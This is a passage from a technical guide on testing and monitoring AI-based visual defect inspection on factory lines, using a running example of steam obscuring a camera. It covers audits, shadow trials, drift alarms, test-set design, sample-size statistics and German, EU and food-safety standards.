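The same gap affects attempts to improve the model. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a way for quality engineers to correct a detector that stores features of normal parts. When the detector wrongly flags a good part, engineers can add that part's features so that it accepts similar parts. When it misses a defect, they can remove stored features that resemble the defect, which makes it more likely to flag similar defects. Engineers who review only flagged images will add many features and remove almost none, so the detector will gradually become less sensitive.

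In *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing*, Erkinov (2026) proposes saving only the image sections with high anomaly scores for people to label, and regularly updating the detector's store of normal examples with current material. If a plant took that material from carpet the detector had passed, it would add any missed defects to the store as examples of good carpet.

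### Auditing passed parts

In a random audit, inspectors examine some of the parts that the system passed. If they check 500, the expected number of defects is

$$500 \times \frac{10}{9{,}850} \approx 0.5 \quad\text{in clear air, and}\quad 500 \times \frac{40}{9{,}880} \approx 2.0 \quad\text{in steam.}$$

One day's audit is therefore weak evidence. Inspectors would find no defects on about one steamy day in eight, and at least one on about four clear days in ten. An alarm triggered by two or more defects would detect 61% of steamy days and go off falsely on 9% of clear ones. Ten days of audits would separate the conditions well, because the expected count is about 5 defects in clear air and 20 in steam, but by then the line would have passed 400 defective parts.

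The audit estimates the number of missed defects even less precisely. If inspectors find two missed defects, the 95% confidence interval for the total among that day's passed parts runs from about 5 to 143. The audit also takes a lot of work. Checking a hood at Silverline took 82 seconds before the new station, and at that rate 500 parts would take more than 11 hours.

Inspectors can find more defects by concentrating on parts that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 600 of the 9,880 passed parts are in this group, and they contain 25 of the 40 missed defects. Checking 250 of them and 250 of the rest would uncover about 11 defects on average, compared with 2 if all 500 were chosen at random from the passed parts. To estimate the total, the factory must then weight each defect found by the number of parts in its group divided by the number checked, which is 2.4 for parts near the threshold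 and 37 for the rest. This helps less if steam lowers the scores of defective parts to about the level of good ones.

Statisticians have designed more efficient audits for pass-or-fail inspections. Danila, Steiner and MacKay, in *Routine Assessment of a Binary Measurement System*, use the overall pass rate that a factory already has in its records. Severn, Steiner and MacKay, in *Assessing a binary measurement system*, combine recent inspection history with repeated inspections of failed parts and targeted verification.

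Repeated inspection can replace a perfect reference if the errors on each attempt are independent. In *Assessing a Binary Measurement System with Varying Misclassification Rates* (2012), Danila, Steiner and MacKay note that this assumption is widely criticized and propose a model that lets error rates vary from part to part. The repeat inspections still need to take place in clear air, because if steam hides a scratch on five consecutive passes, the system gives the same wrong answer five times and appears reliable.

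Auditors also make mistakes. *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) examined the apparent false alarms of a detector for coated sensors and concluded that most were faint but real defects that inspectors had labelled as good. The researchers could see the detector's markings when they made this judgment, which may have influenced them. Audits should use the part itself rather than stored images, because steam that hid a scratch from the model may also hide it from a person.

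### Sending known defects down the line

A factory can send parts with known defects past the camera and count how many the system rejects, instead of searching for rare missed defects. Out of 20 such parts, the system should catch about 18 in clear air and 12 in steam. If the factory investigates whenever the system catches 15 or fewer, it will detect about 95% of steamy days and raise a false alarm on about 4% of clear days. This works far better than the audit of 500 passed parts and takes much less work.

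The revised European rules for sterile medicines, quoted in PDA Letter, require manufacturers to test automated inspection equipment with representative defects before start-up and at regular intervals during the batch. The rules don't specify the interval, according to *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)*. The interval matters a great deal on a line with intermittent steam, because the test before start-up takes place before the washers have warmed up.

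The test also has to cover the whole system. *Requalification of an Automatic Inspection System (AVI)* distinguishes requalification from a functional test, which checks only that the sensors work, and recommends a full requalification every year, or at least every two years. *Number of samples in PQ/validation* describes how manufacturers repeatedly run a set of samples, about 20% of them defective, for the initial qualification. Repetition shows whether the machine is consistent, but running four defective parts five times gives less information about recall than running 20 different defective parts.

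A test set of known defects can't show whether a model misses an unknown kind. The developers of the popsicle-stick model knew about pale prints, off-centre text and missing pieces of logo. A test set made from those defects might have given excellent results even if the model passed smudged prints. Such a set may also be too easy, particularly if someone made the defects deliberately or if images of the same parts are in the training data. Handling scratches the test parts over time, and staff must make sure that every one comes back off the line.

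### Running a new model silently

In silent or shadow running, a factory gives a new model the same live images as the old one, but only the old one controls the reject mechanism. This tests the new model in the line's real lighting, dirt and steam without letting its mistakes affect production.

To compare the two models, inspectors need to check only the parts on which the models disagree. Where the models agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those parts don't affect the difference in their error counts. Suppose that on the steamy day the new model catches 85 of the 100 defects, including all 60 that the old one caught. It also rejects 70 good parts, 40 of which the old model rejected too.

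| Parts on which the models disagree | Number |
|---|---|
| Defects that only the new model rejects | 25 |
| Good parts that only the new model rejects | 30 |
| Good parts that only the old model rejects | 20 |

The factory checks 75 of 10,000 parts and learns that the new model catches 25 more defects but also rejects 10 more good parts. This check does not reveal the 15 defects that both models miss, so the factory still needs an audit or known defects to estimate recall.

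The 55 parts that only the new model rejects would normally continue to packing. Unless somebody diverts them for inspection, the factory will have to judge them from images alone. The trial must also last long enough to include images taken in steam, or it will lack them just as an ordinary held-out set does.

### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares recent images with a reference set and warns when they differ. It needs no labels and can run all day. The simplest kind tracks average brightness. Barberena and colleagues used a small untrained network to reduce each image of a metal part to a single number, then tested whether the numbers from two sets of images came from the same distribution.

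One of their tests uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). A kernel $k$ gives a high value to similar images and a low value to different ones. If $x$ and $x'$ are reference images and $y$ and $y'$ are new ones, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')].$$

When the two sets have the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, so the terms cancel. The test then gives a p-value, the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed if the distribution had not changed.

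The table compares this p-value with the accuracy of a defect detector on the same simulated changes. The accuracy measure, mAP50, summarises precision and recall, and counts a defect as found if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough.

| Simulated change | MMD p-value | mAP50 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 84.2 | – |
| Brightness | 0.01 | 81.2 | 3.0 |
| Vibration | 0.04 | 76.6 | 7.6 |
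| Noise | 0.03 | 74.1 | 10.1 |
| Particles | 0.04 | 45.6 | 38.6 |

MMD and the three other alarms in the study detected all four changes. But MMD gave its strongest alarm for brightness, which did the least harm, and a weaker one for particles, which cut the detector's score almost in half. A p-value measures the evidence that images have changed, not how the change affects the decisions.

With enough images, even trivial changes will set off an alarm. If average brightness varies from part to part with a standard deviation of 3 levels, the difference in mean brightness between two days of 10,000 parts each has a standard error of about 0.04 levels. A lamp change that brightens the images by 0.2 levels would set off the alarm, although it would affect hardly any detector.

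The alarm can also miss harmful changes. In the earlier steam example, metal brightened to 152 and a scratch to 134. If the camera has automatic exposure, it may darken the image until the metal is back at 120, which puts the scratch at 106. Average brightness is then almost normal, but the scratch's contrast has fallen from 30 levels to 14. A new kind of defect can affect average brightness even less. A small scratch hardly changes the mean of a whole image, so the average would barely move even if every part had one.

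Alarms based on richer features have the same weakness. The drift filter that Abbassi and colleagues built rejected 59% of the bottle images but only 29% of the stick images, even though F1 had fallen more on sticks (47 points) than on bottles (17 points). The filter scored the smudged prints as fairly normal. The model had correctly classified 58% of the bottle images that the filter rejected.

The size of each batch matters too. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift. A common industrial measure, the population stability index, sorts values into bins and compares the reference share $p_i$ in each bin with the new share $q_i$:

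$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

At the usual limit of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 samples a day, but on only 1.6 days with 200 samples a day. With ten bins and 50 samples, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 for a single feature, which is close to the limit.

In Singh's experiment, MMD rarely gave false alarms but detected almost none of the drift he introduced. It detected every change in the metal-part images, however, so its usefulness evidently depends on the data and the settings. Singh also concludes that a stricter significance level greatly reduces false alarms, but his tables list the same counts with and without it.

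A drift alarm is most useful as a prompt for staff to send known defects down the line, which shows within minutes whether recall has fallen. Scheduled tests are also needed because the alarm may miss a change. If the change is harmful, adapting the model to unlabelled images may recover some of the loss. Barberena and colleagues added the MMD between old and new features to the training objective. This raised mAP50 with particles present from 45.6 to 63.4, still about 21 points below the original level.

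### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate the model's accuracy from its outputs. Many classifiers give a confidence with each prediction. If predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level, the classifier is *calibrated*, and its average confidence equals its accuracy. Developers can calibrate a model on validation images, but calibration may fail when the images change. Gutierrez warns that models are often overconfident about things they have never seen, such as a new pen mark on each part.

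The results for sticks and bottles show how badly such an estimate can fail. Abbassi and colleagues calibrated both models and used the validation images to choose a confidence threshold for each. A plant might monitor the share of predictions above that threshold and assume that accuracy rises and falls with it.

| | Confident predictions: validation | Confident predictions: production | Correct predictions: validation | Correct predictions: production |
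|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks | 90.8% | 82.3% | 94.6% | 76.3% |
| Bottles | 95.7% | 96.0% | 93.6% | 67.3% |

For sticks, the share of confident predictions fell by 8.5 points while accuracy fell by 18.3, so the plant would have noticed a problem but underestimated it. For bottles, confidence rose slightly as accuracy fell by 26 points. About 93% of the bottle model's wrong predictions in production had confidence above the threshold.

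Agreement between models has a similar limitation. In the silent trial, the old and new models agree on 99.25% of parts, yet the old one misses 40% of the defects. Because defects are rare, the agreement figure mostly reflects thousands of good parts. Comparing the models only on rejected parts would help, but it would still exclude the 15 defects that neither model detects.

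## How to build a test set that represents the factory

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 brackets a day, about 100 of them defective, and a hot washer stands beside the inspection camera. On cold mornings, steam from the washer drifts across the view. To find out how well its inspection system will work in winter, the factory needs test images from winter production, including images of defective brackets in steam. It also needs to know how often steam appears, and it should set the threshold and the pass mark before anyone sees a score.

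### Listing the conditions

Maintenance logs record when staff cleaned the lens and replaced the lamp, and shift records show when false rejects piled up. Operators know things that nobody writes down, such as which door lets in the afternoon sun. The night shift will give a different list from the day shift. According to Metrology News' *Image Processing VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 Part 2 Standard Clarified and Expanded* (2024), the German guideline on specifying vision systems emphasizes such influences so that supplier and user can identify them during planning. VDA's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Qualitätsmanagement* (2026), a non-binding guide from the German car industry association, lists fluctuating light, dirt and vibration. Gutierrez adds dead camera pixels.

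Each condition needs a sign that a person or a program can recognise, or nobody will be able to sort the images. For steam, the factory can fix a card with a white patch and a black patch at the edge of the view, at the same distance as the brackets. Steam adds the same veil to both patches, so the veil cancels in the difference between them. If the patches read $W$ and $B$ in clear air and $W'$ and $B'$ in steam, the transmission is

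$$t = \frac{W'-B'}{W-B}.$$

If the readings are 220 and 20 in clear air and 212 and 92 in steam, the difference falls from 200 to 120, so $t$ is 120/200, or 0.6. The calculation requires fixed exposure and contrast settings. A dirty lens also lowers the card's contrast, but the drop lasts for days, while steam comes and goes within minutes. To detect a moved camera, VDA recommends checking whether fixed features such as screws, edges and holes appear where they should.

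| Condition | Sign | Share of winter production |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air, regular light | None of the signs below | 72% |
| Thin steam | $t$ from 0.6 to 0.9, changing quickly | 11% |
| Dense steam | $t$ below 0.6, changing quickly | 4% |
| Low sun | Bright band across the empty belt | 5% |
| Dirty lens | Card contrast low all day | 8% |

The example assumes that no two conditions overlap. If steam and a dirty lens often occurred together, the combination would need its own row, because their joint effect isn't the sum of their separate effects.

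### Estimating how common each condition is

The shares should be measured in parts rather than hours, because line speed can vary with conditions. If steam is present for 20% of winter working hours and the line runs at 70% of its normal speed during those hours, only about 15% of the brackets pass through steam.

For missed defects, the relevant share is each condition's share of defective parts, which can differ from its share of production. If steamy mornings account for 15% of production and cold tools double the defect rate then, those mornings produce 26% of the defective parts. The calculations below assume the same defect rate in every condition.

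A camera that logs the card with every bracket provides hundreds of thousands of readings, but the precision of the estimate still depends mainly on the number of days. Suppose that over 60 recorded winter days, the daily share of steam averages 15% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error is $20/\sqrt{60}$, or about 2.6 points, so the long-run share could plausibly be from 10% to 20%. This range doesn't account for the possibility that next winter may be colder.

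### Collecting across days, lots, cameras and cleaning cycles

If staff clean the lens every Friday evening and collect test images every Monday, the test set will contain only images taken with a clean lens. It is better to collect images on different weekdays and shifts, from several lots of raw material and from every camera on the line. A program can pick the times at random so that staff don't clean the lens just before collection.

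Every condition in the test set, such as steam, needs images of both good and defective parts, so that a model can't get a high score by recognising the condition instead of the defects. Each condition also needs images from several production lots and cameras, because if all the steamy images come from camera 2, nobody can tell whether a low score is due to the steam or the camera.

The factory should record these details when it takes the image, because it can rarely reconstruct them later. Erkinov's proposed carpet system stores the time, the loom and the type of lighting with each image it saves for labelling. Gutierrez recommends a database that lets staff retrieve images by date and time, balance the data by part or by day, and break down results by part and defect. The bracket line would also record the lot number, the camera, the lamp's age, the date of the last lens cleaning and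 the card reading.

### Splitting by day or lot

Once the images are in the database, the developer assigns whole days to training, validation or testing, so that brackets made around the same time stay in the same set. If one lot of metal ran on Tuesday and Wednesday, both days belong in the same set. All photographs of the same bracket also belong in one set, even if they were taken under different conditions.

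*Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) shows why this matters with a study of automated optical inspection of circuit boards. Inspection machines often flag good solder joints as defective, and operators then recheck the boards by hand. A second model can filter out these false calls before they reach the operator. The researchers wanted it to remove at least 40% of the false calls while missing no more than 1% of the real defects. They call the missed defects slips.

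They split the records by time into an earlier and a later half. They set aside a random 20% of the earlier half as an ordinary test set and used the rest to build the models. They then cut the later half into five consecutive slices, each the same size as the test set. Two models, both ensembles of decision trees, met the targets on the random test set when averaged over ten training runs. The table shows these models' results on the later slices, in percent.

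| Later slice | Balanced random forest: slips | Balanced random forest: false calls removed | Random forest: slips | Random forest: false calls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 10.2 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 48.7 | 14.6 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 65.3 | 15.0 | 65.4 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 78.0 | 10.9 | 76.0 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 41.5 | 11.0 | 39.7 |

Both models had slip rates at least five times the 1% limit from the first slice onwards. The rates don't rise steadily after that, so slow ageing is an unlikely explanation. Pfab and Rothering found clusters in the data that appeared only in certain periods. A random split puts examples from each of the earlier periods into both training and test data.

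The models' success on the random test set was unreliable. The summary score counts a run that breaks the slip limit as slightly below zero, and its standard deviation was about 0.4 for both models. That spread suggests that only about half of the balanced forest's runs, and about seven in ten of the other model's, stayed within the limit. The study also used tables of measurements from the inspection machines, so it did not directly test the effects of steam or lamps. Engineers may change the acceptable limits for those measurements over time, which is a shift with no optical cause.

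Ignoring time appears to be common. Pfab and Rothering checked eight further papers on machine learning in circuit-board assembly and found that seven neglected changes over time. They recommend checking for such changes before splitting the data, or at least using the latest records as the test set.

The bracket line could train on data up to mid-January and test on data from late January and February. This measures how the model will do on days it hasn't seen, as a test should, but it requires some steamy days both before and after the split date. A factory with only two weeks of steam might have to alternate blocks of several days between training and testing instead, which would make the result somewhat optimistic.

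### Leaving a condition out of training

Testing on new steamy days shows whether a model trained on steamy images can handle more steam, but not how it will perform under a condition nobody listed. To estimate that, the developer can keep one condition, such as low sun, out of training, augmentation and threshold setting, then test on it.

The drawback is that a model trained without low sun will probably handle it worse than one trained with it. A compromise is to train several trial models, each without one of the listed conditions, and test each on the condition it lacks. The final model then trains on all the conditions. The trials indicate how well the training method handles conditions missing from the training data, though a condition outside the list may be worse than any on it.

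### Fixing the threshold and the pass mark beforehand

Pfab and Rothering also measured how much choosing a threshold after the test can inflate a model's score. When they used the test labels to choose the threshold, XGBoost, another tree-based method, removed an average of 92.5% of false calls without exceeding the slip limit. When they set thresholds beforehand by cross-validation, its average score was 16%, because most of the ten runs exceeded the limit. Although XGBoost ranked the cases better than any other model they tested, a factory that installed it with those thresholds would have had poor results.

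Baitieva and colleagues measure the share of good parts that pass when 2% of defects are missed. This measure has the same limitation because its threshold comes from the test labels, so it gives the best result a factory could achieve.

For the bracket line, the developer chooses and records a threshold using data from the validation days, which must include defective brackets and some steam. If the line will use a different threshold in steam, the developer also records the rule for switching, which can depend only on information available to the system at the time, such as the card reading.

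The same document should state the pass mark. Three of the four earlier false-call papers that Pfab and Rothering reviewed in detail had no success criterion, and the fourth had a target for slips but none for false calls. The bracket factory might require the system to miss no more than 5% of defects across winter production and no more than 10% in any one condition. The factory should also repeat the training with several random seeds if it wants to judge the method as well as one particular model.

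### Photographing the same parts in clear air and steam

Some combinations are too rare to collect by waiting. Dense steam is present during 4% of winter production, or about 400 brackets a day, four of them defective. The line would need 15 average winter days to make 60 defective brackets in dense steam, and to find them without relying on the system, inspectors would have to examine all 6,000 brackets made in those conditions.

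Making the steam is quicker. The factory gathers 100 defective and 100 good brackets, sends them past the camera in clear air, then turns off the washer's extractor fan and sends them past again. Steam from the washer is better than fog from a stage machine, whose droplets are a different liquid and may scatter light differently. Staff use the card to keep the transmission within the range they recorded on real winter mornings.

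Half of the brackets should go through steam first, so that a lamp warming up or a lens getting wet doesn't favour one condition. Staff should dry each bracket between runs and check it for new scratches. They should also repeat the trial on several days, since the steam on any one day may be unusually even.

Staff can use the same method for a dirty lens by mounting a dirty protective window in front of it, and for low sun by waiting for a bright afternoon. Computed images can fill the remaining gaps, such as steam denser than the washer can safely produce. These images leave out some of what happens before light reaches the sensor, so their results belong in a separate, labelled row and should never count towards the pass mark.

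Synthetic changes are still useful for screening models. Piovano, Verna and colleagues compared three versions of the YOLO object detector on bakery defects, under ordinary conditions and under controlled synthetic changes, as part of a model-selection framework that accounts for the cost of quality. A factory could use such a comparison to narrow ten candidate models to three before spending a morning testing them with real steam.

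### When people cannot see the defect either

Inspectors should label the bracket itself, in clear air and good light, as they would in an audit, because steam may hide the scratch from them too. The paired photographs then share that label.

Inspectors who haven't seen the clear image can also check whether the defect is visible in the steamy one. Suppose the system misses 12 defects only in steam, and inspectors can't find nine of them in the steamy images. More training will probably help little with those nine, and the money would be better spent on a fan. The other three are reasonable targets for augmentation. Gutierrez advises against expecting a model to detect what a trained person could not distinguish, although software can sometimes detect a faint difference in grey level that a person would miss on an ordinary screen.

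Inspectors also disagree about brackets in clear air. The raw percentage of agreement hides this when defects are rare. Suppose two inspectors each examine 1,000 brackets and each mark 20 as defective, but only 10 brackets appear on both lists. They agree on 98% of all brackets, though on only 10 of the 30 that either of them marked. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

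where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if both marked brackets at random at the same rates. Here $p_e$ is 96.1% and $\kappa$ is 0.49, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance.

Three inspectors working separately can settle many cases, and measuring the depth of the scratch can settle others. Some will remain doubtful, and dropping them makes the test easier than the job because the line will keep producing them. It's better to report the result with and without them. If the system misses 4 of 100 clear defects and passes 7 of 10 doubtful brackets, its miss rate is 4% without the doubtful brackets and 10% if all of them count as defective.

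### How many parts the test needs

A system that misses none of the defects in a small test may still miss many in production. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses among $n$ independent defects is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper 95% bound of about

$$p_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the system misses no defects in the test, 60 defects put an upper bound of 5% on the miss rate, and 300 put it at 1%. Good parts bound the false-reject rate in the same way.

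Requiring a perfect score can reject a decent system. A system with a true miss rate of 2%, well within the 5% limit, has only a 30% chance of getting through 60 defects without a miss. A larger test can allow a few misses and give the same assurance.

| Misses allowed | Defects needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Defects needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
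| 2 | 124 | 628 |

If the test set contains 124 defects and the factory allows up to two misses, the system with the 2% miss rate passes 55% of the time. The factory has to choose between paying to add more defects to the test set and rejecting more good systems.

These numbers apply to each condition separately, so showing a miss rate below 5% in all five conditions takes about 300 images of defective brackets. The same 60 brackets can appear in every condition.

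The defects must also be independent. If 60 brackets come from six lots of ten, and defects from the same lot resemble one another, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number per lot and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a lot. With a correlation of 0.2, the 60 defects are worth about 21, and a perfect score bounds the miss rate at only 14%.

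### A paired test of steam

Suppose the trial with 200 brackets in thin steam gives these results.

| | Correct in steam | Wrong in steam |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in clear air | 176 | 14 |
| Wrong in clear air | 2 | 8 |

The system is wrong on 10 brackets in clear air and 22 in steam, or 5% and 11%, a difference of 6 points. Only the 16 brackets with different results carry information about the effect of steam. If steam made no difference, each of the 16 would be equally likely to go wrong in either condition, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2, in either direction, is

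$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{16}{0}+\binom{16}{1}+\binom{16}{2}}{2^{16}} = \frac{274}{65{,}536} \approx 0.004.$$

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. The approximate 95% interval for the difference is 2 to 10 points. With 200 brackets in clear air and a different 200 in steam, the same error rates would have given a p-value of about 0.03.

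The overall difference mixes missed defects with false rejects, so the factory should also test each separately. Suppose that among the 100 defective brackets, the system misses 12 only in steam and 1 only in clear air. This gives a p-value of 0.003, which is evidence that steam hides defects. Among the 100 good brackets, it rejects 2 only in steam and 1 only in clear air, which is no evidence that steam affects false rejects.

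A small p-value shows that steam made a difference on the days of the trial, but not that the difference would be 6 points in every kind of steam.

### What to report

A full report gives missed defects and false rejects for every condition, with confidence intervals. In the running example, each condition has 100 defective and 100 good brackets.

| Condition | Share | Defects missed (95% interval) | Good parts rejected (95% interval) |
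|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, regular light | 72% | 4% (1.6–9.8) | 6% (2.8–12.5) |
| Thin steam | 11% | 15% (9.3–23.3) | 7% (3.4–13.7) |
| Dense steam | 4% | 40% (30.9–49.8) | 12% (7.0–19.8) |
| Low sun | 5% | 6% (2.8–12.5) | 20% (13.3–28.9) |
| Dirty lens | 8% | 8% (4.1–15.0) | 9% (4.8–16.2) |
| Production-weighted | 100% | 7.1% | 7.3% |

The miss rate is highest in dense steam, and the false-reject rate is highest in low sun. On a winter day with 100 defective brackets, the production-weighted rates amount to about 7 missed defects and 720 false rejects. The system fails both of the factory's requirements, because its weighted miss rate exceeds 5% and it misses more than 10% of defects in both kinds of steam. Relative drops can be reported only in addition to these figures.

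The same brackets appear in several conditions, and a faint scratch is likely to be missed in all of them, so the results in different conditions are not independent. This widens the 95% interval for the weighted miss rate of 7.1% from plus or minus 2.9 points, the figure under independence, to as much as plus or minus 4.6 points. The developer can estimate the interval by drawing brackets at random with replacement many times, keeping all photographs of a bracket together, and recalculating the rate each time.

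Testing more defective brackets in clear air would narrow this interval. More images of dense steam would hardly help, because dense steam has only 4% of the weight. The shares are also uncertain. If dense steam accounts for 6% of production instead of 4%, and clear air for two percentage points less, the weighted miss rate rises to 7.8%.

Test results should give separate miss rates for winter and summer. In summer, with no steam or low sun and the same share of production inspected through a dirty lens, this system would miss 4.3% of defects and pass the test.

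### Weighting by frequency or equally

Factory managers usually want to know how many errors to expect, and weighting each condition by its share of production gives that estimate. Weighting every condition equally instead raises the bracket line's calculated miss rate from 7.1% to 14.6%.

It is reasonable to want the higher figure, because the shares come from one winter and could be wrong. Errors in a rare condition also cluster in time. If dense steam lasts for 40% of one bad day, the system will miss about 18 defects that day, compared with 4 on a clear day, and most of them may go to the same customer. A test made up mostly of clear-air images could hide this problem.

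But an equally weighted score depends on how someone happened to divide the conditions. If the factory merges thin and dense steam into one condition, the equally weighted miss rate falls from 14.6% to 9.9%, although neither the system nor the steam has changed. The production-weighted rate stays at 7.1%. A supplier could improve an equally weighted score by splitting the easy conditions into smaller ones.

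The choice of weighting can change which system scores better. Suppose a rival misses 7% of defects in clear air, 9% in thin steam and 20% in dense steam, and matches the current system otherwise. Its production-weighted miss rate is 7.8%, slightly worse than the current system's 7.1%, but its equally weighted rate is 10.0%, much better than 14.6%. There is little reason to choose the rival if the factory sends the 400 brackets a day that pass in dense steam to a human inspector, because the current system then misses 5.7% of the remaining defects and the rival 7.3%.

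Weighting each condition by its share of production is better than weighting all conditions equally for estimating costs and choosing between systems, provided that each condition also has its own limit. The limit guards against a disastrous result in a rare condition without overstating how common that condition is. Equal weights are a reasonable stopgap when nobody knows the shares.

### What standards require

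Germany has the most detailed published guidance among the documents considered here. The engineering associations VDI and VDE and the machine builders' association VDMA jointly issue a series numbered 2632. The part on acceptance, VDI (2017), calls for checks on several indicators that it describes as not directly related to classification performance, including insensitivity to contamination. This separation doesn't suit a camera near a washer, because a dirty lens affects performance by changing the classifications. A buyer can ask for the classification test to be run once with a clean lens and once with a dirty one.

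That part also discusses the pros and cons of testing with a catalogue of samples and with parts from current production, according to Imaging and Machine Vision Europe's *Standard to classify vision systems published*. A catalogue can guarantee enough defects of each kind, while current production supplies the real mix of parts and conditions. The bracket line's procedure uses both.

VDI/VDE/VDMA's *Industrielle Bildverarbeitung* (2020) covers acceptance sample sets, hypothesis testing with a sampling plan, how to calculate the sample size and the acceptance limit, and a procedure for cases with relatively few sample parts. A strip of flat steel may have too many surface defects for anyone to check each one, so VDI/VDE/VDMA's *Machine vision/industrial image processing* (2023) proposes a different evaluation that doesn't need the true class of every defect. The associations replaced this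 draft with a final version in 2024.

The VDA guide recommends proving an AI inspection system's suitability with the methods used for inspections that end in a verdict, such as good or bad. It warns that a model's confidence score is not a measured value. A supplier therefore can't prove capability by showing that the average score lies far from the threshold, as it might for a measured diameter. It has to show that the system makes correct decisions on parts with known labels.

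Validation is traditionally stricter in medicine and food. According to ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, the EU's draft annex on AI to its manufacturing rules for medicines sets requirements for intended use, acceptance criteria and the independence of test data. Splitting data by day or lot is one way to keep the test data independent.

In food production, a *critical control point* is a step where control is essential to prevent a safety hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Muriki argues in *Trust, but verify* that AI inspection used as a critical control point needs the same validation as any other, and that these systems are reaching food lines faster than the protocols to validate them. Critical control points normally have a set limit, regular monitoring and a planned response when the limit is broken. For a camera that looks for glass in jars, the limit might be a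 minimum number of test jars it must catch when steam is present, and the response might be to hold every jar filled since the last successful check. Inspecting a bracket for cosmetic scratches does not need this much rigour.

The FSA Science Council, which advises Britain's Food Standards Agency, is more restrictive. It accepts AI for tasks such as anomaly detection, provided there is human supervision, validation, documentation and routine verification, but says AI must not replace human judgement at critical decision points. On that view, a person should make the final safety decision even if the camera performs excellently in steam.

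### When to refresh the set

A test set goes out of date when the factory changes. Reasons to add images include a new lamp, camera, supplier or type of defect, or a condition missing from the original list. The VDA guide sorts changes into three classes. After a change to the model, such as new weights or new decision logic, the factory records the version, and it repeats the capability test if the change affects inspection results. Substantial changes to the part, the sensors or outside influences need a case-by-case review, which may lead to a new assessment. A new method, a new kind of data or a first use in the organisation counts as a new system. Under this scheme, retraining the bracket model would require a repeat test if it altered any decisions, and moving the washer closer to the camera would require a review.

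If the factory replaces the whole test set each time, it can no longer compare results. Suppose last year's model missed 7% of defects on last year's set and this year's model misses 9% on the new one. The new model may be worse, or the new set may be harder. If the factory keeps a core of images unchanged, it can compare both models on the same images. It should also run the old model on the new images to see how much the change in conditions alone has affected the score.

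The factory should also keep the core's physical brackets, protected from rust and scratches, so that staff can photograph them again if a new camera is installed and the old images no longer match the system's input. When a customer changes the specification, inspectors must relabel all the images, including the core's, and keep the old labels for comparison.

The core becomes less reliable as developers repeatedly test models on it. If a developer tries 20 versions of a model on the same 60 defects, and each has a true miss rate of 5% with independent errors, there is a 61% chance that at least one version will catch all 60 by luck. Real versions make many of the same errors, so the chance is lower, but the best score will still be too high. The factory can limit this by keeping part of the test set hidden from developers and using it only for final acceptance.

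The rest of the set can change each winter. Images from new steamy days go in, and the oldest images move permanently to the training data. The factory may need to protect its supply of fresh labels. The false-call filter, for example, saves work because operators stop checking the boards it clears, but those checks used to provide the labels. Pfab and Rothering suggest random sampling as a simple remedy, so audits of passed parts can supply the next test set as well as monitor the current system.
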